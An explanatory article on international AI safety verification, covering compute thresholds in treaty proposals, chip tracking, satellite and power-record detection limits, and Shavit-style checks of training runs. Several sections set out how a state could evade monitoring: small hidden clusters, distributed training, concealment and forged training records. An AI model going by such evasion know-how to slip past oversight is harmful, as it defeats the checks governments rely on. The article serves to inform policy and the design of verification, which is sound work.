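# Compute monitoring, joint red teaming and shared technical safeguards as international AI safety measures

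## What are compute monitoring, joint red teaming and shared safeguards?

Compute monitoring, joint red teaming and shared safeguards are three kinds of technical cooperation that states can use to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). These dangers include AI that helps people make biological weapons or break into computer networks, and AI that escapes human control. A model from one country can do damage in another, so no state can deal with the problem by acting only within its own borders. But a state that limits its AI while others do not may fall behind. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments may therefore refuse to limit their own AI unless they can check that others keep to the same limits.

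*Compute* is the processing that computer chips do to train or run AI. An *AI chip*, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor designed for the large parallel calculations this involves. Compute monitoring means finding out where such chips are and what their owners do with them. The simplest version needs no new technology. Foreign inspectors visit a data centre, count the chips, look for signs of tampering and set up cameras. The *Summary* of verification methods from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants a halt to the most advanced AI, describes this approach. A state that accepts it reveals the location and size of its data centres, has to let foreigners or their instruments into buildings that also hold commercial and perhaps military secrets, and gives up the option of training a large model unseen.

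*Red teaming* is an attempt to make an AI system do harm or fail, to find its weaknesses. It is joint when, for example, testers from two governments spend three weeks trying to get the same chatbot to help with a biological weapon, and then compare their findings. The host state lets outsiders attack a model that its own companies built, so the outsiders also learn the model's weaknesses. The host, in turn, might infer some of what the visitors' government knows from the questions its weapons experts put to the model. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities as a case where cooperation could leak national security information.

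A *safeguard* is a technical measure that prevents or limits harm from an AI system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a common one, a filter that detects and blocks harmful content in user inputs or model outputs. If developers in one country give the design of such a filter to developers in another, they have shared a safeguard. They reveal how the filter works, which may help someone look for its gaps, and they give up any advantage they had as its only users. The recipients must allow a foreign design into their own systems. Sharing safeguards is the least intrusive of the measures because it doesn't require anyone to enter another developer's facilities, but it doesn't show that the recipients ever turn the filter on.

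The measures also support one another. In adversarial training, developers construct inputs that make a model fail and then train the model to handle them, so they can use a red team's findings to build a safeguard. Testers also need to know that they are testing the right model. Baker and colleagues point out that, whatever the rule, much of verification consists of identifying which models, data and code a developer really used.

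### How developers train and run a model, and what FLOP counts

A large AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, and these numbers are the model's *parameters*, or weights. During *training*, developers feed the network enormous amounts of text or other data, split into small pieces called tokens (a text token is a word or part of one), and an algorithm adjusts the parameters whenever the network's output is wrong. According to Bengio and colleagues, the main stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Later stages refine the model for particular uses and need less compute. *Running* a model, also called inference, means giving the finished model an input and letting it calculate an output.

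The unit of account is the *FLOP*, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers; FLOP/s is the number that a chip performs each second. For most language models a short formula gives the total for a training run:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Estimation*, the research group Epoch AI's guide to its database of AI models, explains the six in the formula. As a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, in which the algorithm works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations, adding four more. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* notes that this rule of thumb ignores the calculations by which a model relates tokens to one another, which matter more as texts grow longer. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token,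 the formula counts only those parameters.

AI Tower's *Compute FLOPs* uses GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, as an example. The model has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Multiplying those two numbers together and then by six gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. An Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, but Epoch AI says large training runs usually reach 30 to 50 per cent of the peak. At 40 per cent, a thousand A100s would need about 29 days to train GPT-3.

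The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Inside Privacy's summary of the report by Bengio and colleagues. That is more than 300 times the compute used to train GPT-3. At the same efficiency, a run of this size would occupy about 100,000 of the same chips for three months. Newer chips are faster, so fewer would be needed, but the run would still require a large data center.

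Running a model takes little compute per use but a lot in total. Each token needs only a forward pass, at two FLOP per parameter, so the total matches the compute used for training once users have put three times as many tokens through the model as it was trained on. For GPT-3 that would be 900 billion tokens. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and 900 billion tokens is about 1,300 for each of them, or two pages of text. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that running models already took most AI compute, with Amazon's cloud business putting the share at 90 per cent. One copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips, but a popular service needs thousands, and they sit in data centres for the same reasons as training chips: power, cooling and fast connections.

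Outsiders often have to guess the formula's inputs. Epoch AI based its estimate for GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time, and classes it among estimates that may be off by a factor of about 30 in either direction. A limit on training compute would mean little if it depended on figures this uncertain, which is the basic reason monitoring requires some access.

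### Why compute and not data or algorithms

AI developers need compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the best of these to govern because it is detectable, excludable (an owner can keep others from using it), quantifiable, and produced by a very concentrated industry.

Much of this follows from chips being physical objects. They draw power and give off heat. By one estimate, a cluster of 20,000 H100s needs more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. A chip that one user is occupying is also unavailable to others. Data and algorithms, by contrast, can be copied at almost no cost, and withdrawing the original doesn't remove the copies. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. People are hard to copy, but they are also hard to measure, and they have rights to privacy and free association.

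Chips can also be counted in practice, at least roughly. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, without a treaty or inspections. New chips should be easier to count because their production depends on a few companies. The Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

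The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists whose views are not necessarily those of the United Nations, notes that current techniques for understanding the inside of an AI model are too weak to prove anything about it to another party. Frontier AI here means the most capable general-purpose models. If a verifier cannot tell what a model will do by inspecting it, there is more reason to examine the hardware that produced it. The brief also repeats Sastry and colleagues' case and adds that compute is necessary, since the amount used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months for a decade.

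Compute is only a rough proxy for danger, and there are reasons to expect it to become less accurate. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, and some specialised models may be dangerous while needing little of it. Bengio and colleagues observe that recent gains have come increasingly from work done after the main training stage and from letting models calculate for longer when they answer, and a count of training FLOP fully captures neither. Even a verifier who knows where every chip is has to find out what the chips are doing. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, stresses that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime take the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Compute is still a better target for monitoring than the alternatives, and the strongest reason seems to be the concentration of the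 chip industry.

Experts disagree about how feasible that is. The UN brief lists human audits, tamper-resistant software records, mechanisms in the hardware and protection for whistleblowers as ways to check a developer's claims. It records expert estimates for hardware mechanisms that would satisfy rival states, ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They see much worse prospects for detailed rules on mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons. Baker and colleagues also think verification is achievable but warn that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been stress-tested. The brief is not independent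 support for either paper, because Baker, Harack and Trager all took part in the expert roundtable behind it.

### Provers, verifiers and what they need to settle

Research on verification borrows two terms from computer science. The *prover* is the party that must show it complies with a rule, and the *verifier* is the party that checks. Shavit assumes a prover who may gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. This reasonably describes a state under a treaty, and it means that a check can deter cheating by making detection likely enough, even if it cannot make cheating impossible. In an agreement between two states, each would normally be the prover for its own chips and the verifier for the other's.

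Suppose a state declares eight data centres and reports that they only run chatbots. The verifier has to ask whether the state has left out a ninth data centre or a job running at one of the eight. Baker and colleagues treat these as separate problems because they call for different tools. Satellites and informants may find an undeclared building, but they will not find a hidden computation inside a known one.

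The state's declaration may be false. For example, a job it reported as running a chatbot may have been training a new model. Similarly, in joint red teaming, a host could give the visitors a weaker model than the one it plans to use. MIRI suggests requiring proof that the code and weights being tested match those in training or deployment.

Checking can also reveal secrets. A verifier could settle many questions by copying all the data in the eight buildings, but it would also obtain the models. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose one way to avoid this. The verifier receives only hashes, which are short fingerprints of the data entering and leaving a data centre. It may later require the prover to produce the matching data inside a facility that checks them without showing them to the verifier. The UN brief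 warns that even a data centre's location or capacity could reveal other strategic information, so a state with nothing illegal to hide may still resist inspection.

### National rules, joint work and binding agreements

Koopmanschap and Barten divide an international agreement into the rules, the institution that enforces them and the technical mechanisms that check compliance. Compute monitoring falls mainly under technical mechanisms, as does red teaming when a rule requires tests, but states can start either without a treaty. They can use compute monitoring, joint red teaming and shared safeguards at different levels of commitment.

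In *parallel national action*, each government makes rules for its own companies. These rules may be similar across countries, but the governments have no obligations to each other. The United States did this in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share the results of their red-team tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 without breaching any obligation to other countries. *Joint work* brings officials or scientists from several countries together, for example to test a model or write a common test method, and any of them can stop. A *binding agreement* creates obligations between states and usually includes some means of checking compliance. Under the START treaties, for example, Russia let US inspectors examine its missiles.

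The UN brief describes a reporting scheme that could operate at any of these levels. A developer gives notice before it trains a highly capable model, and the company that supplies the compute confirms the notice before it grants access to the chips. One government could require this at home, two governments could exchange the notices they receive, or governments could send them to an international body under a treaty.

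The prover, meaning the party that must show it is complying, changes from one level to the next. A government that oversees a company can demand its records and prosecute it for lying. Under a treaty, the prover may be a state with its own intelligence service and hackers, and with authority over the employees who might report a violation. A method that is good enough for domestic regulation can fail badly against such a state, so a technique's success with cooperative companies is weak evidence that it would work between rivals.

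## Could a state hide the chips that an agreement covers?

A state could probably hide a thousand AI chips, but hiding a hundred thousand would be very hard. A thousand hidden chips matter more if an agreement sets a low limit on training, because a state needs few chips to break such a limit.

### What proposed agreements would limit

Most proposals set a *compute threshold*, an amount of compute above which an agreement forbids, licenses or monitors an activity. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which give numerical thresholds. One is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which presents MIRI's draft of a full treaty. The other three are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep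 the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025).

| Proposal | Bans training above | Licenses or monitors training above | Licenses or monitors chip clusters above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) |

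An *H100-equivalent* is the computing capacity of one H100, whose peak speed is about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Miotti and colleagues would also ban clusters above roughly 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre would ban those above roughly 100,000.

The highest threshold for a ban is a thousand times the lowest. A developer could train GPT-3 again under all four proposals, although the MIRI draft would require inspectors to approve the run. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would break only the MIRI limit. The largest runs of 2025, at more than 10²⁶ FLOP, would also break Al Ramiah's limit, but the other two proposals would require only a licence.

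Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so they chose a low number. The low number also leaves a margin for better algorithms.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The draft's purpose is to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks, until they can do so safely. People could keep using existing AI. The United States and China would form the first Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections, receive the states' declarations and propose changes to the thresholds. Either country could veto the Technical Body's decisions.

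A developer planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would report it in advance and give the technical body supervised access to the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve it in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. Existing models need a separate rule, because by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. The draft bans further training of these models beyond 10²³ FLOP but doesn't try to stop people from running them.

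The rules on chips are stricter than the rules on training might suggest. Any group of chips larger than 16 H100s, in one place or linked to work together, would have to sit in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would submit a register of these clusters, listing the location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers of the chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days and announce any transfer 14 days ahead. A broken chip would count as working until the technical body had arranged to certify its destruction. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, so for the owner of a small cluster the change would resemble moving to a cloud service.

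A state that suspected a hidden site could request a short-notice inspection, called a challenge inspection. The host would have 24 hours to grant access, and each country would have to accept up to 20 a year. But the Executive Council must approve each one by consensus, which appears to let the United States or China block an inspection of its own territory. Both countries would also run independent verification efforts, and either could treat a refusal as evidence.

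Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would forgo some useful AI, give up the American lead and risk leaking sensitive information. They also say the political will for it does not exist yet and propose starting with voluntary disclosures.

### Monitored chips, new chips and hidden chips

To enforce any agreement of this type, states have to prevent misuse of the chips they monitor, bring newly made chips under monitoring, and find existing undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten propose this division and ask how each task changes as a violation requires fewer chips.

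Koopmanschap and Barten expect control over monitored chips to hold up well, but they conclude that an agreement would fail first at finding hidden chips. Inspectors who know where a chip is can check the work its owner declares and have the power cut if the checks fail. Control over new chips also depends little on the threshold, because inspectors follow each chip separately. Finding hidden chips becomes harder as the threshold falls, since smaller facilities look more like ordinary buildings.

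Their analysis covers specialised AI chips but not consumer graphics cards, and they don't address how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

### Tracking new chips and registering old ones

New chips are easier to track because the industry is so concentrated. According to Scher and colleagues, TSMC makes most AI chips on versions of a single manufacturing process, which probably only two or three plants support. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that frontier AI chips need, and no other firm can match its scale. Inspectors could tell an AI chip from a phone chip by its large high-bandwidth memory and its specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. They would follow it from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a declared building. A plant whose output they could not track would have to stop making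 AI chips. A state could not realistically make frontier chips in a secret plant at present, because the factories required are too large and complex to build covertly.

TSMC is based in Taiwan, whose disputed status complicates any treaty that China helps to lead. Scher and colleagues cite a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under a three-way agreement with the United States. China's own chip industry, which is small but growing, may be a harder problem because the state under suspicion would also host the factories.

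A register of chips already sold has to start from the sales records of chip makers, distributors and companies that assemble servers. Scher and colleagues expect that even a classified government programme bought its chips through a traceable channel at some stage. The main gap is smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years, so this hidden stock would gradually lose much of its value if its owners could not replace it, but a violator might need it for only a month.

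Epoch AI's public count gives some idea of how many chips can be traced through records. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) control about two-thirds of the world's AI compute. It did not trace 4.5 million of the 20.2 million chips in its count to a particular company. It attributes 1.12 million of these to China, and *AI Chip Owners* groups the other 3.36 million under "Other". Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of them, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, and a very high one, since a million H100s would draw about a gigawatt.

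Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified facilities that house only 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips, or about three million. The share is low partly because Epoch AI looked only for large facilities. According to its *Methodology*, researchers find candidate sites through news and satellite images, then study the images, building permits and company disclosures. In a typical result, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts (MW) of power for its computers. The estimate draws on satellite images, a model of how much power the visible cooling equipment can handle, regulatory filings and the chips available to Google.

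It is encouraging that nobody had to enter the building, but Google files permits and has no treaty to evade. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns against relying only on permits and company publications, and recommends imagery as an independent check. Small sites are also easy to overlook. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI says that many data centres below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute.

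### Ten ways to look for a violation

A state looking for undeclared chips has more than satellites at its disposal. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe ten methods and group them by the cooperation they require:

- **No consent from the suspected state:** remote sensing by satellite or aircraft, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. They call these *national technical means*, a term from arms control for the tools with which one state watches another without its consent.
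- **Access to the suspected state's territory:** inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers.
- **Rules about the design of chips:** chips that report their location and chips that report unauthorised use.

Governments have used most of these methods for other purposes. The IAEA checks what states declare about their nuclear sites against satellite images, which it also uses to plan inspections. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. Three whistleblowers who exposed the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch were awarded a total of $83 million after the bank settled for $415 million. The methods that depend on new chip designs have no such record. Wasil and colleagues consider none of the ten methods reliable alone and argue for combining them, so that each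 makes up for the weaknesses of another.

The methods also differ in the sizes of facility they suit. Scher and colleagues rate satellites as very useful to international verifiers for clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, and as somewhat useful at 1,000. They rate sales records and whistleblowers as very useful at every size down to 16 H100-equivalents. So verifiers would depend mainly on documents and people for small clusters.

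Baker and colleagues also count the suppliers of a data centre's other specialised components as useful witnesses. They recommend adapting design information verification, an IAEA practice in which inspectors check a building against its plans. In a data centre, this could reveal a hidden room with undeclared chips.

### What satellites and power records can detect

The best public evidence on satellite detection comes from Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it identified every data centre in its sample above 10 MW, roughly the power 10,000 H100s need. It missed the four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW.

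Koopmanschap and Barten therefore put the limit of reliable detection at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and they acknowledge that the figure is based on a single open study. Four misses are too few to show where between 3.2 and 10 MW the method begins to fail. The detection rate also doesn't account for false alarms, and a search of a whole country might wrongly flag many factories. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Thiergart, warns that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres and may not always distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings.

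A data centre can be recognised from outside mostly by its cooling equipment, and smaller facilities have more ordinary cooling equipment. This is a physical reason to expect a limit somewhere in this range.

| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Cooling equipment | Ordinary sites with similar cooling or power use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | smelters, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines |
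| 1,000 | about 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | standard air-conditioning units | mid-size businesses, of which the US has millions |

Ten thousand H100s fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but a row of cooling towers beside it would be conspicuous. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. A cluster of 100 H100s fits into a 12-metre container, and its cooling would stand out less because 43 per cent of American commercial buildings have the same kind of air-conditioning unit.

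Electricity records are also more useful for finding large data centres than small ones. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, which is probably too low. An inspectorate could check a list of that length, even with the smelters and cryptocurrency mines that also draw steady power. Above 0.1 MW, the estimate rises to 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, before counting other businesses with a steady load. Verifiers also need the electricity company's cooperation, and a facility with its own generator might not appear in the company's records.

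Other sensors help mainly once a site is under suspicion. Infrared images may show that a building stays at nearly the same temperature all day. Aircraft can resolve details of a few centimetres, but the state can refuse them entry to its airspace. Ground sensors can pick up vibrations from cooling equipment, even underground, but someone has to place them near the site.

### What deliberate concealment changes

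These estimates describe facilities that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could hide clusters of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They also stress that there is little research on concealment. Intelligence agencies may do better than researchers using open sources. Scher and colleagues think agencies can probably locate data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but this is a judgement rather than a measurement like Clymer's.

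A treaty could make concealment itself a violation. Under the MIRI draft, states would promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other national technical means, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in several treaties. They would also promise not to hide anything from these systems. Verifiers would still have to find a camouflaged data centre, but they could then establish a violation without learning what its chips computed.

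More efficient chips will make compute easier to hide. Epoch AI projects that the Omaha site will hold 904,000 H100-equivalents in 2028 and use 395 MW to power its computers, or about 0.44 kW per H100-equivalent, compared with 1.2 kW today. At the 2028 ratio, a 10 MW facility would contain about 23,000 H100-equivalents. So even if satellites can still detect every 10 MW building, the smaller buildings they miss will be able to hold more compute.

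### How long a hidden cluster would need

An H100 that runs at 40 per cent of its peak speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s. The time that a cluster needs to reach a threshold is then:

time in seconds = threshold in FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴)

By this calculation, 1,000 H100s would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to reach a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten thousand H100s would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time.

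| Ban | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (Scher and colleagues) | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre) | 79 years | 8 years | 10 months |

Scher and colleagues assume less precise arithmetic, which is faster, and 50 per cent efficiency. On those assumptions, 1,000 H100s would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under 12 days, and all the other times would fall by the same proportion.

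Satellites alone could not enforce the MIRI ban, since a cluster that they would probably miss can break it within a month. The draft therefore requires states to declare clusters as small as 17 H100s. A group of 16 would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, or two years on the faster assumptions. But a rule that covers such small clusters is very hard to verify. The draft gives states 120 days to locate and consolidate every covered cluster. The accompanying plan sets targets for monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but it estimates that the search for those between 16 and 100 will take about two years.

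Al Ramiah's limit is about as low as satellites can enforce. A state that wanted to exceed it quickly would need about 10,000 chips, which Clymer's program would probably find if the building weren't disguised. A state willing to wait ten months would need only 1,000, which would be harder to find.

The bans at 10²⁷ FLOP are much easier to check, because breaking one within a year takes about 80,000 H100s. They are also far more permissive, because licensed developers could train models with up to ten times the 10²⁶ FLOP that the biggest runs passed in 2025. The licensing rules start at 10²⁵ FLOP and at clusters of 100 or 1,000 H100s, so they would be about as hard to enforce as the lower bans.

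### Why a threshold might stop working

A verifier who found every large cluster might still fail to prevent dangerous AI, because the link between training compute and danger can weaken. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how this could happen. Barnett works at MIRI and helped write its draft agreement, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the plan's weaknesses, though he does have a reason to urge governments to act soon.

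Algorithmic progress is the most predictable threat. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose that training a dangerous model today would take 10,000 H100s running for a month. At the slow rate, 1,000 would be enough after about two years, and at the fast rate, after seven months. Satellites can probably find a building that holds 10,000 H100s, but probably not one that holds 1,000. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the required compute by a factor of about seven.

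*Distributed training* spreads one training run over chips in several places. Sixty-three groups of 16 H100s, each small enough to escape monitoring, contain just over 1,000 chips in total. Under the MIRI draft, they would count as a single cluster if they worked together, but a verifier would have to detect that. Long-distance connections are slower than those inside a data centre, which limits this method today, but AI companies keep publishing ways to train with less communication between sites.

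A limit on new training runs also does not cover post-training, which is further training of an existing model, or the gains from giving a model more computing time when it runs. Barnett notes that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Once a dangerous model exists, a state would therefore have to look for clusters far too small to detect from outside. Even if the owner deleted the model, it could not prove that no copy remained.

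### Replies and what they cost

The most direct response to algorithmic progress is to lower the thresholds over time. At the slow rate of progress, a ban's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to about 10²⁴ after two years to cover equally capable models. Each reduction brings more people under the rules and requires verifiers to find smaller clusters. If progress continued, verifiers would eventually need to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it were possible.

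They would therefore restrict the research that causes the problem: more efficient training, distributed training and better AI chips. They admit they dislike the idea, which would limit scientific freedom. States would have to verify compliance by interviewing researchers, following their employment and protecting whistleblowers. The leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, so tracking them may be feasible, but a handful of researchers with ordinary computers could be very hard to find. If AI systems did the research, interviews would miss much of it. Barnett already counts the companies' race to automate AI research among the trends that could end governments' ability to restrain AI.

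A separate limit on post-training closes one loophole, but violations would be even harder to detect. The MIRI draft sets this limit at 10²³ FLOP, which 100 H100s would take about 29 days to reach, and that many chips fit in a shipping container. Miotti and colleagues instead require a licence for changes that make a model more capable. That avoids an arbitrary number, but someone has to judge which changes qualify.

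For AI that becomes dangerous by running longer, Barnett sees some hope if the danger requires a lot of compute, because the large clusters would already be monitored. Otherwise, states would have to check what even small clusters run. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models did not obviously require such checks, but warned that the checks would become harder the longer governments let capabilities advance.

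Consolidating chips in monitored buildings leaves fewer available for distributed training or a secret project. Owners would lose physical control of their hardware and might need to be compensated. Armed forces and intelligence agencies have the strongest reasons to refuse. The MIRI draft would allow less intrusive checks at their facilities, but a rival would most expect to find a secret project there.

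Barnett mainly recommends acting early, because some of these changes are hard to undo. He considers the spread of untracked chips difficult to reverse and algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, whereas a government that refuses inspections may change its mind. He wants governments to count existing chips now, require new ones to report their location, keep chip-making equipment from spreading and encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips. He describes the costs as relatively small, but they would fall unevenly. More renting would probably strengthen the five companies that already control most AI compute, and countries without large data centres would depend on foreign suppliers.

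Barnett also argues that governments should be cautious because no one can identify the point of no return in advance. This is a reasonable argument for cheap measures, but it is weaker for expensive ones because the same uncertainty makes it hard to say how much time they would gain. Counting chips seems the best of the early steps. Scher and colleagues think that large secret government data centres probably do not exist yet, and owners have less reason to hide chips before an agreement than after one. A count made now would give inspectors a figure to check against a state's later declaration.

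## How could an inspector check what declared chips are computing?

An inspector could require the owner of the chips to commit to a record of what the chips computed, then rerun randomly chosen parts of it. If a rerun gives the recorded result, that part of the record is very likely true. Most current designs work this way and differ mainly in whether the record comes from the chips themselves or from the cables that connect them to the outside world. Engineers have built some of the components, but nobody has yet built a complete system.

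### Shavit's design of 2023

Much of this research goes back to a design by Shavit for checking the training of large models. The design relies on what training leaves in a chip's memory. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip holds a portion of the parameters, and their values change with every training step. Each portion contains millions or billions of values, so two different training runs are extremely unlikely to produce the same one. A copy of a portion can therefore serve as a fingerprint of the run.

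The check has five steps:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the work, copies the parameters in memory and stores a hash of the copy where the owner cannot change it.
2. The developer keeps a training record. It contains the settings, the training data in the order of use, and checkpoints, which are copies of the whole model saved along the way. The verifier receives only hashes of this record.
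3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a register of owners. They check each chip's serial number, read the stored hashes and look for tampering. An owner who does not want foreigners in the building can send the chips to a neutral site.
4. The developer produces the training record that accounts for each hash. On a small cluster that both sides trust, a program starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next one and compares the result with the record.
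5. If the record holds up, another program checks it against the rules, such as a limit on compute or a ban on certain training data.

Repeating all of the training would cost as much as the original run, so the fourth step covers only a few stretches of it. Small rounding differences are normal, and the program accepts a stretch if

‖recorded checkpoint − recomputed checkpoint‖ < ε

where ε is a small tolerance that both sides set in advance.

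An inspected chip holds evidence of a forbidden training run only if it took part in the run and saved a fingerprint during it. Shavit assumes that each chip saves one fingerprint every ten days on average, which gives it a 95 per cent chance of saving at least one in a month. A run of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 49,000 H100s for a month at full speed. If the owner has 100,000 H100s, nearly half would hold evidence, and 60 inspections a year would be enough to catch each such run with 90 per cent probability. Catching a run the size of GPT-3's among the same 100,000 chips would take about 24,300 inspections a year.

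Catching any run of 10²⁵ FLOP worldwide would take an estimated 232,000 chip inspections a year, assuming there are ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require about 232 inspectors; the IAEA had 280 in 2021. Epoch AI's count has since reached 20.2 million chips, which would roughly double the work if those chips were as fast as the estimate assumes.

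All this assumes that the register is complete, that tampering with a chip leaves visible damage, and that dangerous models still require large training runs. It also assumes that a developer cannot forge a training record, a problem Shavit leaves open. The fourth step adapts an earlier method called Proof-of-Learning, and researchers had already constructed false records that passed it. A state has advantages over those researchers, because it knows the true record and may use more compute for the forgery than for the training. Requiring the developer to commit to the data and settings before training starts, when it cannot yet know which fingerprints the chips will save, is a partial remedy. But in some reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, the developer cannot commit to the data in advance because they do not exist yet.

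The design also needs chips with suitable security features, but in 2023 owners already had hundreds of thousands of chips without them. An agreement that had to wait for new chips would take years to cover most of the world's compute, so more recent designs don't require changes to the chips.

### Fingerprinting what goes in and out

A *network tap* is a device that copies or fingerprints the data passing through a cable. Cankaya and colleagues propose routing every cable between a data centre and the outside world through a gateway that contains these taps. The gateway sends the verifier only a hash for each group of data packets, and the owner keeps the data in case the verifier later asks for it to be checked.

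The verifier's device could steal the owner's secrets, and the owner could tamper with the device. To guard against both risks, the design splits the light in the optical fibre so that each side receives the same signal and can check the other's work. A splitter can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, with no electronics that could hide a malicious function. The owner independently computes the same hashes as the verifier's device and would notice if the device sent anything extra.

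The gateway also has to stop the owner from smuggling results out in ordinary traffic. It overwrites the parts of each packet that could hold a hidden message, using random numbers that the two sides generate together so that neither controls them. It then releases the packets on a fixed schedule, which greatly reduces how much information their timing can carry.

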